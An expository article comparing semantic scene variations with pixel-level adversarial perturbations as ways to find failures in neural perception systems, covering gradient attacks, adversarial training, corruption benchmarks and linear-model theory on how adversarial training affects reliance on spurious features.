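# Semantic scene variation and pixel-level perturbation as sources of perception failure

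## Changing the scene and changing the pixels

A neural perception system is a trained network that turns sensor readings, usually camera images, into a description of the surroundings, such as which objects are present, where the lane runs and how far away the next car is. Cars, robots and drones rely on these systems, which sometimes fail on inputs that people find easy. Researchers look for these failures either by changing something meaningful in the scene, such as the weather, the lighting, an object's pose or the shape of the road, or by adding a small, calculated change to the image's pixels. Most early work on robustness focused on pixel changes. Its critics argue that scene changes reveal weaknesses that matter more in practice: reliance on cues that merely happened to accompany the right answer in the training data, and fragility when conditions differ from those in training.

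*Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2017) writes the path from world to answer as one function applied to the result of another, in a notation that covers both kinds of change. The scene s is a list of scene parameters, which describe the world rather than the image, such as sun angle, fog density, object pose and road curvature. The renderer r is the program that turns these parameters into an image; outside the laboratory, a camera takes its place. The network f turns the image into an answer, so the output of the whole system is f(r(s)).

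A semantic scene variation replaces the scene s with another scene s′ and either leaves the correct answer unchanged or changes it in a known way. For example, adding fog doesn't change the correct label for a pedestrian, while tightening a bend changes the correct steering angle, which a simulator can compute. A pixel-level perturbation leaves s unchanged and adds an array of numbers δ to the finished image r(s), so the network receives r(s) + δ.

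### Attacks on the pixels

Without a limit on δ, one could replace the whole image, so researchers cap the size of δ with a norm, a formula that reduces an array to a single number. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one value. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. All images within distance ε of the original form the norm ball, and ε is the budget. *VanillaBench* (2026) lists the standard budgets on *RobustBench* (2020), a public leaderboard of robust models. They are 8/255 in ℓ∞ for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are collections of 32-by-32-pixel photographs; 4/255 in ℓ∞ for the larger photographs of ImageNet; and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10. A budget of 8/255 lets each colour value move by up to 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. Most work uses ℓ∞. On CIFAR-10, the leaderboard has 98 models for the 8/255 budget and 20 for the ℓ2 budget.

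Finding a harmful δ inside the ball is an optimisation problem. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, which gets an approximate answer in one pass:

1. Run the image x through the network and compute the loss L, a number that grows as the answer gets worse.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, with the same routine that training uses for the network's weights. For every pixel value, the gradient gives the direction that raises the loss.
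3. Keep only the sign of each entry and move every value by ε in that direction: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L).

Such small changes cause errors because they all shift the output in the same direction and add up across many pixels. In a linear unit with n inputs and an average weight of size m, the attack shifts the output by εmn. The limit ε on the change to each pixel stays fixed while n grows with the size of the image, so the total shift is greater for larger images. At ε = 0.25, one of the networks that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked misclassified 89.4 per cent of the altered images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

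Projected gradient descent is a stronger attack that repeats the step. It starts at a random point in the ball. At each step, it moves every value by a small amount α in the direction of the gradient's sign, then clips any value more than ε from the original back to the edge of the ball. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used seven steps of 2 brightness levels within a budget of 8 levels when training on CIFAR-10. They also restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly. This is decent evidence that gradient methods come close to the worst point in the ball, but it doesn't rule out a worse point that the search missed. Certified robustness is a stronger property because it requires a proof that the output stays the same over a stated set of inputs.

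Adversarial training uses the attack as a source of training data. At each step the trainer attacks the current network and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a minimum over a maximum, with θ for the weights and y for the correct label:

min over θ of the average, over training pairs (x, y), of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

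The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. Using a one-step attack for the inner maximum, Goodfellow and colleagues cut the 89.4 per cent error to 17.9 per cent. On CIFAR-10, which proved harder, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3 per cent of clean images correctly and 45.8 per cent under a 20-step attack. The same architecture with ordinary training reached 95.2 per cent on clean images. The ten leaderboard models that *Auto-ART* (2026) tests at this budget have robust accuracies (accuracies under attack) between 43.21 and 70.69 per cent. The leaderboard uses a tougher set of attacks than the 2017 evaluation did, so the real gain is larger than the gap between 45.8 and 70.69. The best of the ten still misclassifies more than a quarter of small, simple photographs under attack.

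### Searches over the scene

A scene search works the same way but varies s instead of the pixels, trying values s′ within stated ranges until the loss on f(r(s′)) is high. In *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, Dreossi, Jha and Seshia (2018) tested an emergency-braking system by varying another car's distance ahead, its distance to the side, and the brightness of the image.

A gradient-based search over scene parameters has to pass gradients through the renderer. In *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018) built a renderer with exact derivatives. The chain rule then gives the effect of a lighting parameter on the loss by multiplying the lighting's effect on the pixels by the pixels' effect on the loss. Many high-quality renderers offer no derivatives. For one of these, the open-source program Blender, Zeng and colleagues estimated gradients by rendering the scene with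 a parameter slightly raised and slightly lowered, then comparing the losses. Other searches skip gradients and try points on a grid, at random, or by an evolutionary method that generates new candidates from the most damaging ones.

Scene parameters also have no common scale. A colour value runs from 0 to 255, a position has no natural limit, and a rotation is measured in degrees, so no single ε fits them all. Zeng and colleagues avoided this problem by limiting how much the rendered image could change. Liu and colleagues instead limited how much the lighting and geometry could change, a constraint they called a parametric norm ball. This allowed much larger pixel changes as long as the image stayed realistic.

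*Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* (Seshia, Jha and Dreossi), the later journal version of the braking paper, gives a definition that covers both kinds of search. Given an input x, the goal is to find an x* that belongs to a set of admissible inputs, lies no further than α from x, and changes the network's behaviour by at least β. A pixel attack admits nearly any image and relies on the distance limit to keep the correct answer fixed. A scene search relies mainly on the admissible set, which consists of the images the renderer can produce within the stated ranges.

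### How the two spaces differ in size and shape

A colour image of 1000 by 600 pixels has 1.8 million values. With 256 levels for each, the number of possible images has more than four million digits. The braking test had only three parameters and covered them by sampling. A typical driving test also has few enough parameters to name, but scene descriptions can be longer. Zeng and colleagues used 14 numbers for one object in Blender (five for the lights and three each for colour, position and rotation). The renderer of Liu and colleagues can handle over 100,000 variables when the search can move every vertex of an object's surface mesh.

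Size is only part of the difference. If a white lane marking has the pixel value 250 and the wet asphalt beside it has the value 20, shifting the marking sideways by one pixel, as a slight drift of the car would do, changes the pixels along its edges by 230 levels. That is nearly the full range, and about 29 times a budget of 8/255. Yet for a marking 300 pixels long, the shift alters only 600 of the image's 600,000 pixels. Darkening the whole image by 2 per cent changes nearly every pixel, but none by more than 5.1 levels, so the result stays inside the 8/255 ball. It would fall outside the tighter 4/255 ball, because pixels brighter than 200 would change by more than 4 levels. Which change counts as larger also depends on the norm. Under the ℓ1 norm, which adds up all the absolute changes, darkening an image of medium brightness is a change about eleven times as large as shifting the marking.

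So the images produced by varying three scene parameters form a thin, curved sheet in a space of 1.8 million dimensions. Moving an object takes the image out of the norm ball almost at once, while dimming the light keeps it inside for longer. A robustness result for the ball therefore covers only a small part of the sheet, and almost all the images it does cover are ones that no setting of the three parameters would produce. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point about human vision. Images that are close in norm look alike to people, but images that are far apart in norm may look alike too.

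### Worst cases and averages

A second distinction, between worst-case and average-case failure, applies to both scene changes and pixel changes. Worst-case failure is failure on the worst input a search can find. Average-case failure is the failure rate over a stated distribution of inputs, with nobody choosing them to cause failure.

Random and adversarial pixel changes have very different effects, even within the same size limit. As a control, Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on random noise of the same maximum size as their attack. These networks still misclassified 86.2 or 90.4 per cent of attacked images, depending on the kind of noise, compared with 89.4 per cent without such training. The effects of random changes mostly cancel out, while the attack chooses changes whose effects add up.

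In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution* (2021), Madan, Pfister and colleagues rendered about half a million images of 3D objects under random camera and lighting settings, trained networks on them and measured accuracy on new randomly generated images. They then ran an evolutionary search over the camera settings, starting from images that the network had classified correctly. *A Semantic Decoupling-Based Two-Stage Rainy-Day Attack for Revealing Weather Robustness Deficiencies* (2026) takes a related approach, optimising physical rain parameters to attack vision-language models, which match pictures to text.

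*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the usual average-case test for pixel changes. The benchmark applies 15 common corruptions, which are non-adversarial degradations of the image, at five severities each.

| | Worst case | Average case |
|---|---|---|
| **Pixels** | Projected gradient descent in an ℓ∞ ball: accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 87.3 to 45.8 per cent, even after adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | Random Gaussian noise on ImageNet photographs: a ResNet-50 network makes 80 per cent as many errors as the older AlexNet (Hendrycks and Dietterich) |
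| **Scene** | Search over camera settings: an error turns up for over 71 per cent of correctly classified images, after an average camera move of 1.83 per cent (Madan and colleagues) | Random cameras and lights: a ResNet classifies 75 per cent of new images of familiar objects correctly (Madan and colleagues) |

Several popular tests combine features of scene changes and pixel changes. ImageNet-C simulates snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness by editing finished photographs. The photographs contain no record of distance, so the fog cannot thicken towards the horizon as real fog does. Image rotations and shifts use an angle and two offsets to imitate a tilted or displaced camera, but they move the whole picture as a flat sheet and reveal no new side of any object. Stickers and patches are pixel patterns that an attacker designs and attaches to physical objects, so their appearance depends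 on the camera's position. *AdvScene* (2026) therefore treats the risk from a patch as a property of the surrounding scene rather than of a single image.

*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) proposed requiring resistance to most perturbations in a set instead of all of them, arguing that guarding against every one reduces ordinary accuracy too much.

Many published comparisons change both axes at once. Comparing accuracy under projected gradient descent with accuracy on foggy photographs involves a change from pixels towards the scene and also from worst case to average case. If the network is more accurate in fog, either change could be the reason. The difference between worst case and average case can be large by itself. Engstrom and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network with 92.6 per cent accuracy on images rotated by up to 30 degrees and shifted by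 up to 3 pixels. Random choices within those limits reduced accuracy to 60.9 per cent. Accuracy fell to 2.8 per cent when they tried all 775 points of a grid over the same limits and counted an image as misclassified if any point caused an error. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) likewise cites proofs that a network can be robust to random noise and still be vulnerable to attack.

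The quality of the search matters just as much. On the same network, a gradient-based search over angle and offset left accuracy at 62.7 per cent, no better for the attacker than choosing them at random. The loss has many small peaks along these few dimensions, and gradient steps get stuck on them. If the search is weak, the reported worst case for scene changes is really an average case, and scene changes can look harmless compared with pixel attacks, for which gradients work well.

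### Core features, spurious features and distribution shift

The claim that scene changes expose something deeper depends on the distinction between core and spurious features. A core feature of an image determines the correct answer, while a spurious feature only correlates with it in the training data. *DDB* (2025) gives the example of deciding whether a person is blond in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Hair colour is the core feature. Most of the blond people in the collection are women with long hair, so a network can score well by relying on gender and hair length, which are spurious features.

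Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The CelebA classifier will be less accurate on a set of photographs with many short-haired blond men, to the extent that it relied on gender and hair length. Models with higher ordinary accuracy tend to do better under shift too, so researchers also use the term effective robustness for a model's accuracy under shift beyond what its ordinary accuracy predicts.

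Whether a feature is core or spurious depends on the definition. *Salient ImageNet* (2021) counts a visual feature as core if it is part of the object, such as a dog's limbs, and as spurious if it only tends to appear nearby. *DDB* instead defines core features as those that cause the label. A fire engine's colour is core under the first definition because it is part of the object, but its status is debatable under the second, since a fire engine painted white is still a fire engine.

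Failure under a scene change is not enough to show that a model relies on a spurious feature. Madan and colleagues drew camera and light settings from the same uniform distribution for training and testing, independently of object class, so there was no distribution shift and no spurious correlation between scene and label. Their search still found errors close to most of the images it started from. To attribute a failure to a spurious feature, an experimenter has to vary that feature while holding the core feature fixed.

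### The 2018 case for searching a semantic space

Dreossi and colleagues argued in 2018 that research on adversarial failure should prioritize what they called a semantic modification space, the set of changes that could arise naturally where the network operates. In the journal version, they describe this space for a self-driving car as the three-dimensional scene around the vehicle, including the positions and characteristics of other road users.

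Dreossi and colleagues' other main argument rested on the difference between component-level failures, in which the perception network gives a wrong output, and system-level failures, in which the whole vehicle or robot violates a safety requirement. Misreading a car that is too far away to matter is only a component-level failure, but an attack that maximises the network's loss does not distinguish between the two. They wanted the safety requirement to guide the search for failures, and the failures found to be used in further training.

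They wrote that arbitrary pixel modifications are "indeed worth considering with a security mind set", and their proposal was about priorities. Liu and colleagues went further in the same year, arguing that evaluation on pixel norm balls has no security motivation at all, because such perturbations do not correspond to anything in the way real images form. This argument is more convincing for an attacker who can only alter objects on the street, but it goes too far for one who can alter the data between camera and network and so does not need physically plausible changes.

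Researchers also disagree about whether pixel robustness is even a minimum requirement. *RobustBench* describes resistance to small norm-bounded changes as necessary but not sufficient. Seshia and colleagues reply, in effect, that it is unnecessary wherever pixel-level errors never lead to a system-level failure, and that the limited resources of a small embedded device are better used elsewhere. Their position requires a model of the whole system that is good enough to identify which errors are harmless.

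The semantic approach can also miss failures, because it searches only the parameters someone chose to include and depends on how faithfully the renderer draws them. *AdvScene* varies viewpoint, distance and camera properties in reconstructed scenes, but it lists lighting, shadows, weather, motion blur and surface reflectance among the factors it leaves out. A norm ball does not require anyone to choose parameters, since it contains every sufficiently small change to the image, whatever the cause.

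## Theory: why resistance to small pixel changes can increase reliance on spurious features

Many researchers came to expect that protecting a network against pixel attacks would also reduce its reliance on spurious features. This expectation grew out of one explanation of adversarial examples, which are slightly altered images that make a network fail. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that attacks exploit patterns that predict the correct label, even on new images, but can be reversed by a small perturbation. Earlier explanations had attributed adversarial examples to flukes of high-dimensional spaces or of limited training data.

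They made this precise for a two-class problem with label y = +1 or −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, shifted and scaled so that its values have mean 0 and variance 1.

- A feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive, so that its sign tends to match the label's.
- It is robustly useful if the average of [ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] is also positive, with an attacker choosing the worst allowed δ for every image.
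- It is useful but non-robust if the attacker can push that average below zero.

Ordinary training rewards usefulness alone, so a network has no reason to prefer robust features. To test whether non-robust features carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which almost nothing else did:

1. Train an ordinary network on photographs.
2. For each photograph, pick a target class and add a small perturbation that makes the network answer with that class.
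3. Relabel the altered photograph with the target class. To a person, the set now looks mislabelled, with pictures of dogs under the label "cat".
4. Train a new network on the relabelled set and test it on unaltered photographs with their true labels.

With random target classes, the new network classified 63.3 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3 per cent after training on the original data. Guessing would give 10 per cent. The perturbations may also have carried a little robust information about the target class, so a second version assigned each true class a fixed target class. Relying on robust features would then consistently lead to a wrong answer. Accuracy was still 43.7 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 64.4 per cent on a restricted version of ImageNet. The perturbations must contain patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs and help to classify them.

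The experiment shows that non-robust features are one cause of adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues did not rule out other causes, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes a competing explanation: superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons.

### From non-robust to spurious

Making a network resistant to small pixel changes can increase its reliance on spurious features. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020), a review of the field, describes adversarial training as a filter that removes non-robust features from the training set and so forces the network to learn robust ones. That description could suggest that the filter removes spurious features too. According to *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi,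 2022), the few earlier works that considered both problems mostly attributed adversarial vulnerability to spurious correlations that an attacker can manipulate. If that were the only cause, a network that resists attack would have stopped using those correlations.

A feature can be robust to small pixel changes without being core. Its robustness depends on how far an attacker with a given budget can move it, while a core feature is one that determines the correct answer. Suppose a bird classifier relies on the average colour of the background because waterbirds in the training data usually appear over water. This feature is spurious, but an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can move the average by only 8 levels, much less than the usual difference between a lake and a forest. A worn lane marking that is 10 levels brighter than the asphalt is a core feature for lane keeping, but the same attacker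 can erase it by darkening the paint by 5 levels and brightening the road by 5. Adversarial training at this budget would therefore discourage use of the lane marking but not of the background colour.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues noted that the literature had left the distinction between robust and non-robust features vague, and suggested using the language of causality to clarify it. They pointed to training on counterfactual examples, in which a person makes a chosen, meaningful change to the input. *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports that training on broadly similar counterfactuals instead of adversarial perturbations reduces reliance on spurious features.

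Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a case with two Gaussian (bell-shaped) clouds of data, one for each class. Training against an ℓ2 attacker leaves the estimated centres of the clouds unchanged but makes their estimated shape more spherical. The classifier then treats directions with little natural variation as noisier than they are and gives them less weight. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that adversarial training imposes a prior, a built-in preference for some features over others. This prior comes from the attacker's norm, which contains no information about which features are causal.

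### The adversarial loss of a linear model

Moayeri and colleagues analyzed how this preference affects a model when both core and spurious features are available. Their model predicts a number Y from a list of features X, which are jointly Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. The true relation is Y = ⟨X, θ*⟩ + W, where θ* is the list of true weights, ⟨X, θ*⟩ is the sum of each feature times its weight, and W is Gaussian noise with variance σ_w². Every spurious feature has a true weight of zero, so it can correlate with Y only through its correlation with the core features.

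For a model with weights θ, the adversarial loss is the average of the worst squared error that an attacker can cause by adding δ to the features, with ‖δ‖p ≤ ε. Four steps turn it into a formula without an attacker:

1. Write R = Y − ⟨X, θ⟩ for the error without an attack. The attack changes it to R − ⟨δ, θ⟩. By Hölder's inequality, ⟨δ, θ⟩ cannot exceed ε‖θ‖q in size, where q satisfies 1/p + 1/q = 1, and some allowed δ reaches this bound. The attacker picks the sign that makes the error larger, so the worst squared error is (|R| + ε‖θ‖q)².
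2. Expand the square and take averages. The loss is E[R²] + 2ε‖θ‖q · E|R| + ε²‖θ‖q².
3. Substitute the true relation for Y, which gives R = W − ⟨X, θ − θ*⟩. This is a sum of Gaussian variables, so R is Gaussian too, with mean zero and variance σ² = (θ − θ*)ᵀ Σ (θ − θ*) + σ_w². Hence E[R²] = σ². The average size of a Gaussian variable is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, so E|R| = c1σ with c1² = 2/π, or c1 ≈ 0.798.
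4. Split σ² into c1²σ² + c2σ², with c2 = 1 − c1² ≈ 0.363, and complete the square.

The result is Theorem 1 of Moayeri and colleagues:

adversarial loss = c2σ² + (c1σ + ε‖θ‖q)²

The formula is convex in θ, so any local minimum is also the global one. Training can lower two quantities in it. The first, σ, measures how badly the model predicts without an attack and is smallest at the true weights. The second, ‖θ‖q, measures how much the attacker can move the prediction. Only σ matters when ε = 0, so the best model ignores the spurious features. When ε is above zero, moving some weight onto a spurious feature can lower the loss if the fall in ‖θ‖q more than offsets the rise in σ.

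The norm with exponent q is called the dual of the attacker's norm. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual. An ℓ∞ attack leads to a penalty on the ℓ1 norm of the weights, the sum of their absolute values, and an ℓ1 attack leads to a penalty on the largest weight. Splitting one weight of 1 into two of 0.5 lowers the ℓ2 norm from 1 to 0.71 and the largest weight from 1 to 0.5, but leaves the sum at 1. Spreading weight over more features therefore protects against ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, but not against an ℓ∞ attack on features of equal scale.

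Moayeri and colleagues explain the same result as a game between a model and an attacker. If the model uses only core features, an ℓ2 attacker uses its whole perturbation budget on them, so the model benefits from also using the unchanged spurious features. An ℓ∞ attacker can change every feature by ε at once, so using spurious features doesn't help the model avoid the attack.

### A worked example

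Take one core and one spurious feature, each with variance 1, and a correlation of 0.8 between them. The true weights are (1, 0), the noise has standard deviation 0.1, and ε = 0.5. The variance formula becomes

σ² = (1 − a)² + b² − 1.6(1 − a)b + 0.01

for a model with weight a on the core feature and b on the spurious one. At (0.8, 0.2), for example, σ² = 0.04 + 0.04 − 0.064 + 0.01 = 0.026, so σ = 0.161. The ℓ2 norm of the weights is √0.68 = 0.825, and the loss under an ℓ2 attack is 0.363 · 0.026 + (0.798 · 0.161 + 0.5 · 0.825)² = 0.302. Under an ℓ∞ attack the norm is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1, which raises the loss to 0.405.

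| Weights (core, spurious) | Clean squared error | Loss under ℓ2 attack | Loss under ℓ∞ attack | Clean squared error after the correlation vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the true weights | 0.010 | 0.340 | 0.340 | 0.010 |
| (0.93, 0), the best core-only model | 0.015 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.015 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.026 | 0.302 | 0.405 | 0.090 |
| (0.8, 0.15), close to the best model under ℓ2 attack | 0.025 | 0.292 | 0.369 | 0.073 |

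Against an ℓ2 attacker, adding the spurious feature lowers the loss from 0.322, the best a core-only model can achieve, to 0.292. Against an ℓ∞ attacker, adding it doesn't help, because the core-only model at 0.93 is already the best of all linear models.

The last column shows the clean squared error when the spurious feature keeps its variance but loses its correlation with the core feature. At (0.8, 0.2), the error rises from 0.026 to 0.09, while the core-only model stays near 0.015. If the correlation reverses to −0.8, the error reaches 0.154. Both increases occur without an attack on the model. Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with two core and three spurious features. The model that used all five sometimes had the lower error before the shift, but its performance always dropped more when they broke the correlation.

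The result for ℓ∞ changes with the scale of the spurious feature. If the spurious feature is three times as large, a third of the weight has the same effect on the prediction, so the feature adds less to the ℓ1 norm. Weights of 0.8 and 0.05 then give a loss of 0.311 under ℓ∞ attack, below the 0.322 of the core-only model. In this example, using the spurious feature starts to lower this loss once its scale is about 1.25 times that of the core feature. A budget that can corrupt core features, such as the lane marking, may be too small to disturb a large spurious one, such as the background colour.

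These calculations assume unlimited data. In *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023) derived the corresponding loss for a finite training set, which is the average of (|error| + ε‖θ‖q)² over the training examples. They compared it with two standard methods that keep weights small. Ridge regression penalises the sum of squared weights, while Lasso penalises the sum of absolute weights and tends to set many of them to exactly zero. On records of 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each, ℓ∞ adversarial training gave nearly the same weights as Lasso over a range of budgets, and ℓ2 adversarial training resembled ridge regression. Statisticians have known for decades that ridge regression tends to spread weight over correlated features, which is what happens to the spurious feature in the example.

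When a model has more weights than training examples, as most deep networks do, many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly. For this setting, Ribeiro and colleagues also proved that adversarial training with a budget below a threshold selects the perfect fit with the smallest dual norm. For an ℓ2 attack, ordinary gradient descent on a linear model, started from zero weights, reaches the same solution. In this case, a small ℓ2 budget adds no reliance on spurious features beyond what ordinary training produces.

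### When ℓ∞ perturbation reduces spurious reliance

In the theorem of Moayeri and colleagues, the best model without an attacker uses no spurious features, so adversarial training can only leave that reliance at zero or increase it. Real networks usually rely on spurious features even without an attacker. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) studied a model with this property in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* and found cases in which perturbation helps.

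Their task is to classify examples with label y = +1 or −1 from two groups of features. The core features form a Gaussian cluster around yμ1. The spurious features form a cluster around yμ2 in a share ζ of the examples, the majority, and around −yμ2 in the rest, the minority. Each group of features has a separability m = μᵀΣ⁻¹μ, which grows as its two clusters move apart relative to their spread. Because the core clusters overlap, even the most accurate linear classifier makes mistakes with core features alone, and it gains by giving the spurious features some weight. If τ measures how strongly it uses them, its accuracy is

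½ [ 1 + erf( (m1 ± τm2) / √(2(m1 + τ²m2)) ) ]

with the plus sign for the majority and the minus sign for the minority. Here erf is the error function, which gives the share of a Gaussian distribution within a certain distance of its mean.

Full adversarial training is hard to analyse because the attack changes every time the weights do. Wang and colleagues instead use a two-stage procedure. They fit a classifier to clean data, use it once to perturb every training example in the direction that most increases its loss, and fit a second classifier to the perturbed examples. They then compare the two on clean test data in which the spurious feature agrees with the label half the time.

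A simple example shows why the norm matters. Suppose the core and spurious groups each have one feature, with variance 1 around cluster centres at +1 and −1, and the spurious feature agrees with the label in 60 per cent of the training examples. The average signal is then 1 for the core feature and 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 for the spurious one. The best clean classifier gives the spurious feature about 0.10 times the weight of the core feature.

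An ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.1 moves both features by 0.1. This removes a tenth of the core signal but half of the spurious signal, and the weight of the spurious feature relative to the core feature in the second classifier falls to 0.06. An ℓ2 perturbation moves each feature in proportion to its weight, so it mostly changes the core feature. At the ℓ2 budget that Wang and colleagues treat as equivalent, which is √2 times as large, the core feature loses 14 per cent of its signal and the spurious feature 7 per cent, and the relative weight rises to 0.11. The effects on accuracy are small. In the ℓ∞ case, minority accuracy rises from 81.4 to 82.7 per cent, and accuracy on balanced data from 83.9 to 84.1 per cent.

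ℓ∞ perturbation loses its advantage when the correlation is strong. At 95 per cent agreement, the spurious signal is 0.9, nearly as large as the core signal. The perturbation reduces both signals by similar proportions, and the relative weight rises slightly, from 0.76 to 0.77. If the core clusters then move out to +2 and −2, making the core feature easier to learn, ℓ∞ perturbation again lowers the relative weight, from 0.35 to 0.33.

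Wang and colleagues found these conditions over a wide range of settings, with a perturbation budget of 0.01. When the bias was moderate, ℓ∞ perturbation improved accuracy on balanced data for many combinations of separability. When the bias was severe, it helped only if the core feature was more separable than the spurious one, and perturbation under either norm could reduce accuracy if the spurious feature was more separable. Their simulations on synthetic Gaussian data gave consistent results, including some that used ordinary adversarial training instead of the two-stage version.

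This corrects a simple reading of Moayeri and colleagues, that adversarial training can only increase reliance on spurious features. The evidence for the correction is limited, because every test used a linear classifier on two-dimensional synthetic data. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that separability is hard to measure in real images, so practitioners can't yet tell which regime a dataset falls into.

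### Too much sensitivity and too much invariance

Besides increasing reliance on spurious features, training against a norm ball can make a network stop responding to changes that alter the correct label. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) distinguished sensitivity examples, where the network's answer changes but the correct label does not, from invariance examples, where the correct label changes but the network's answer does not. The usual tests of pixel robustness count only sensitivity examples, on the assumption that no perturbation within the budget changes the correct label.

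Let ε* be the size of the smallest perturbation that changes an image's correct label. Norms match human judgement poorly, so some perturbations larger than ε* leave the label unchanged. A network trained with a perturbation budget below ε* may still fail on these larger, harmless changes, while a budget above ε* pushes the network to keep the same prediction even when the correct label has changed.

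In a 1000 by 600 colour image of a driving scene, a distant pedestrian might cover 4 by 10 pixels and differ from the background by 50 levels in each colour channel. Erasing the pedestrian would then be a change with an ℓ2 norm of about 550 levels, whereas darkening the whole image by 2 per cent, at medium brightness, has a norm of about 3,400. Any ℓ2 budget large enough to include the harmless darkening therefore also allows the pedestrian to be erased. A better distance measure would remove this conflict, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing one that always agrees with the correct labels is as hard as solving the classification task.

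A test of this argument used handwritten digits from MNIST, with pixel values between 0 and 1. An algorithm and a human editor tried to make digits look like other digits while keeping the changes within a fixed limit, and 40 people labelled the results. When each pixel could change by at most 0.4 (an ℓ∞ limit of 0.4), at least 70 per cent of the labellers agreed on a new digit for 37 per cent of the algorithm's images and 88 per cent of the hand-made ones.

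One network was proven to keep at least 87 per cent accuracy under any perturbation of this size. Its predictions matched the human labels on 63 per cent of the algorithm's images and 12 per cent of the hand-made ones. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed the original label even for images that people now labelled differently. Networks trained to resist larger perturbations did worse on such images, and every robust network did worse than an undefended one.

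A budget of 0.4 is about 13 times the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10, so most current models are less exposed to this problem. But it can still occur at small budgets. On MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues found that even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 made more invariance errors than an undefended network. For CIFAR-10, they cite earlier work in which perturbations of 32/255 could turn one class into another.

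Their theoretical model connects excess invariance to spurious features. The core feature takes the values ±0.5 and fully determines the true class. The spurious feature takes the values ±1 and is almost unrelated to the class in general, but agrees with it closely in the curated dataset. An ℓ∞ attacker needs a budget above 0.5 to reverse the core feature and above 1 to reverse the spurious one. A classifier that uses only the spurious feature therefore keeps high robust accuracy on the dataset at a budget of 0.99. The spurious feature benefits from its larger scale, as it does in the work Moayeri and colleagues published two years later. A real example is the number of bright pixels in an MNIST image, which predicts the digit 8 fairly well in that dataset and survives a budget of 0.4.

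Tramèr and colleagues suggested training on data in which the spurious feature varies at random. On MNIST, they rotated and shifted the digits during adversarial training. The networks' labels then matched people's more often, but networks trained to resist large perturbations still did worse than an undefended network. This remedy requires knowing which features are irrelevant, which can't be determined from the norm ball.

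### What the linear models leave out

In the theorem of Moayeri and colleagues, each core and spurious feature has its own coordinate, and the attacker's budget applies to those coordinates. In a photograph, the budget applies to pixels, and the same pixels can carry both kinds of feature. Moayeri and colleagues give the example of an object's colour, which may be spurious while its shape is core. Backgrounds fit the assumption of separate coordinates better because they occupy different pixels from the object. But the scale of a background feature inside a deep network depends on what the network computes from those pixels, so one cannot determine it from the image alone, as one can from a feature's variance in the linear model.

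An attack also has the same effect on a linear model at every input, because the term ε‖θ‖q does not depend on the input. A deep network's gradient changes from image to image, so training can make the network resistant around some images and leave it sensitive around others. The theorem also covers only shifts that break a correlation, so it cannot explain the errors that Madan and colleagues found when there was no spurious correlation between scene and label.

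Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, studied a nonlinear two-layer convolutional network on images made of patches. Each class has a robust feature, which is strong but appears in few patches, and a non-robust feature, which is weak but appears in many. They proved that ordinary training mainly learns the non-robust features, and that adversarial training suppresses these and strengthens the robust ones. This supports the view that adversarial training filters out non-robust features. But a feature counts as robust in their model because it is strong, even if it doesn't determine the label. A vivid background that always appeared with one class would therefore count as robust, and adversarial training would strengthen the network's learning of it.

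Linear theory of this kind describes the minimum of a loss, but not the order in which a network learns features. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved that this order can matter even without an attacker. In their data, every coordinate is +1 or −1, and the label depends on whether the first two coordinates are equal. Neither of these coordinates predicts the label alone. A third coordinate is spurious and agrees with the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples.

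A two-layer network trained by ordinary gradient steps learns the third, spurious coordinate first, at an exponential rate. Once the network classifies the majority examples confidently, they contribute little to further learning, and the core feature stays suppressed. With enough coordinates, accuracy approaches 100 per cent on the majority and zero on the minority, even when there is enough data to learn the core rule without the spurious coordinate present.

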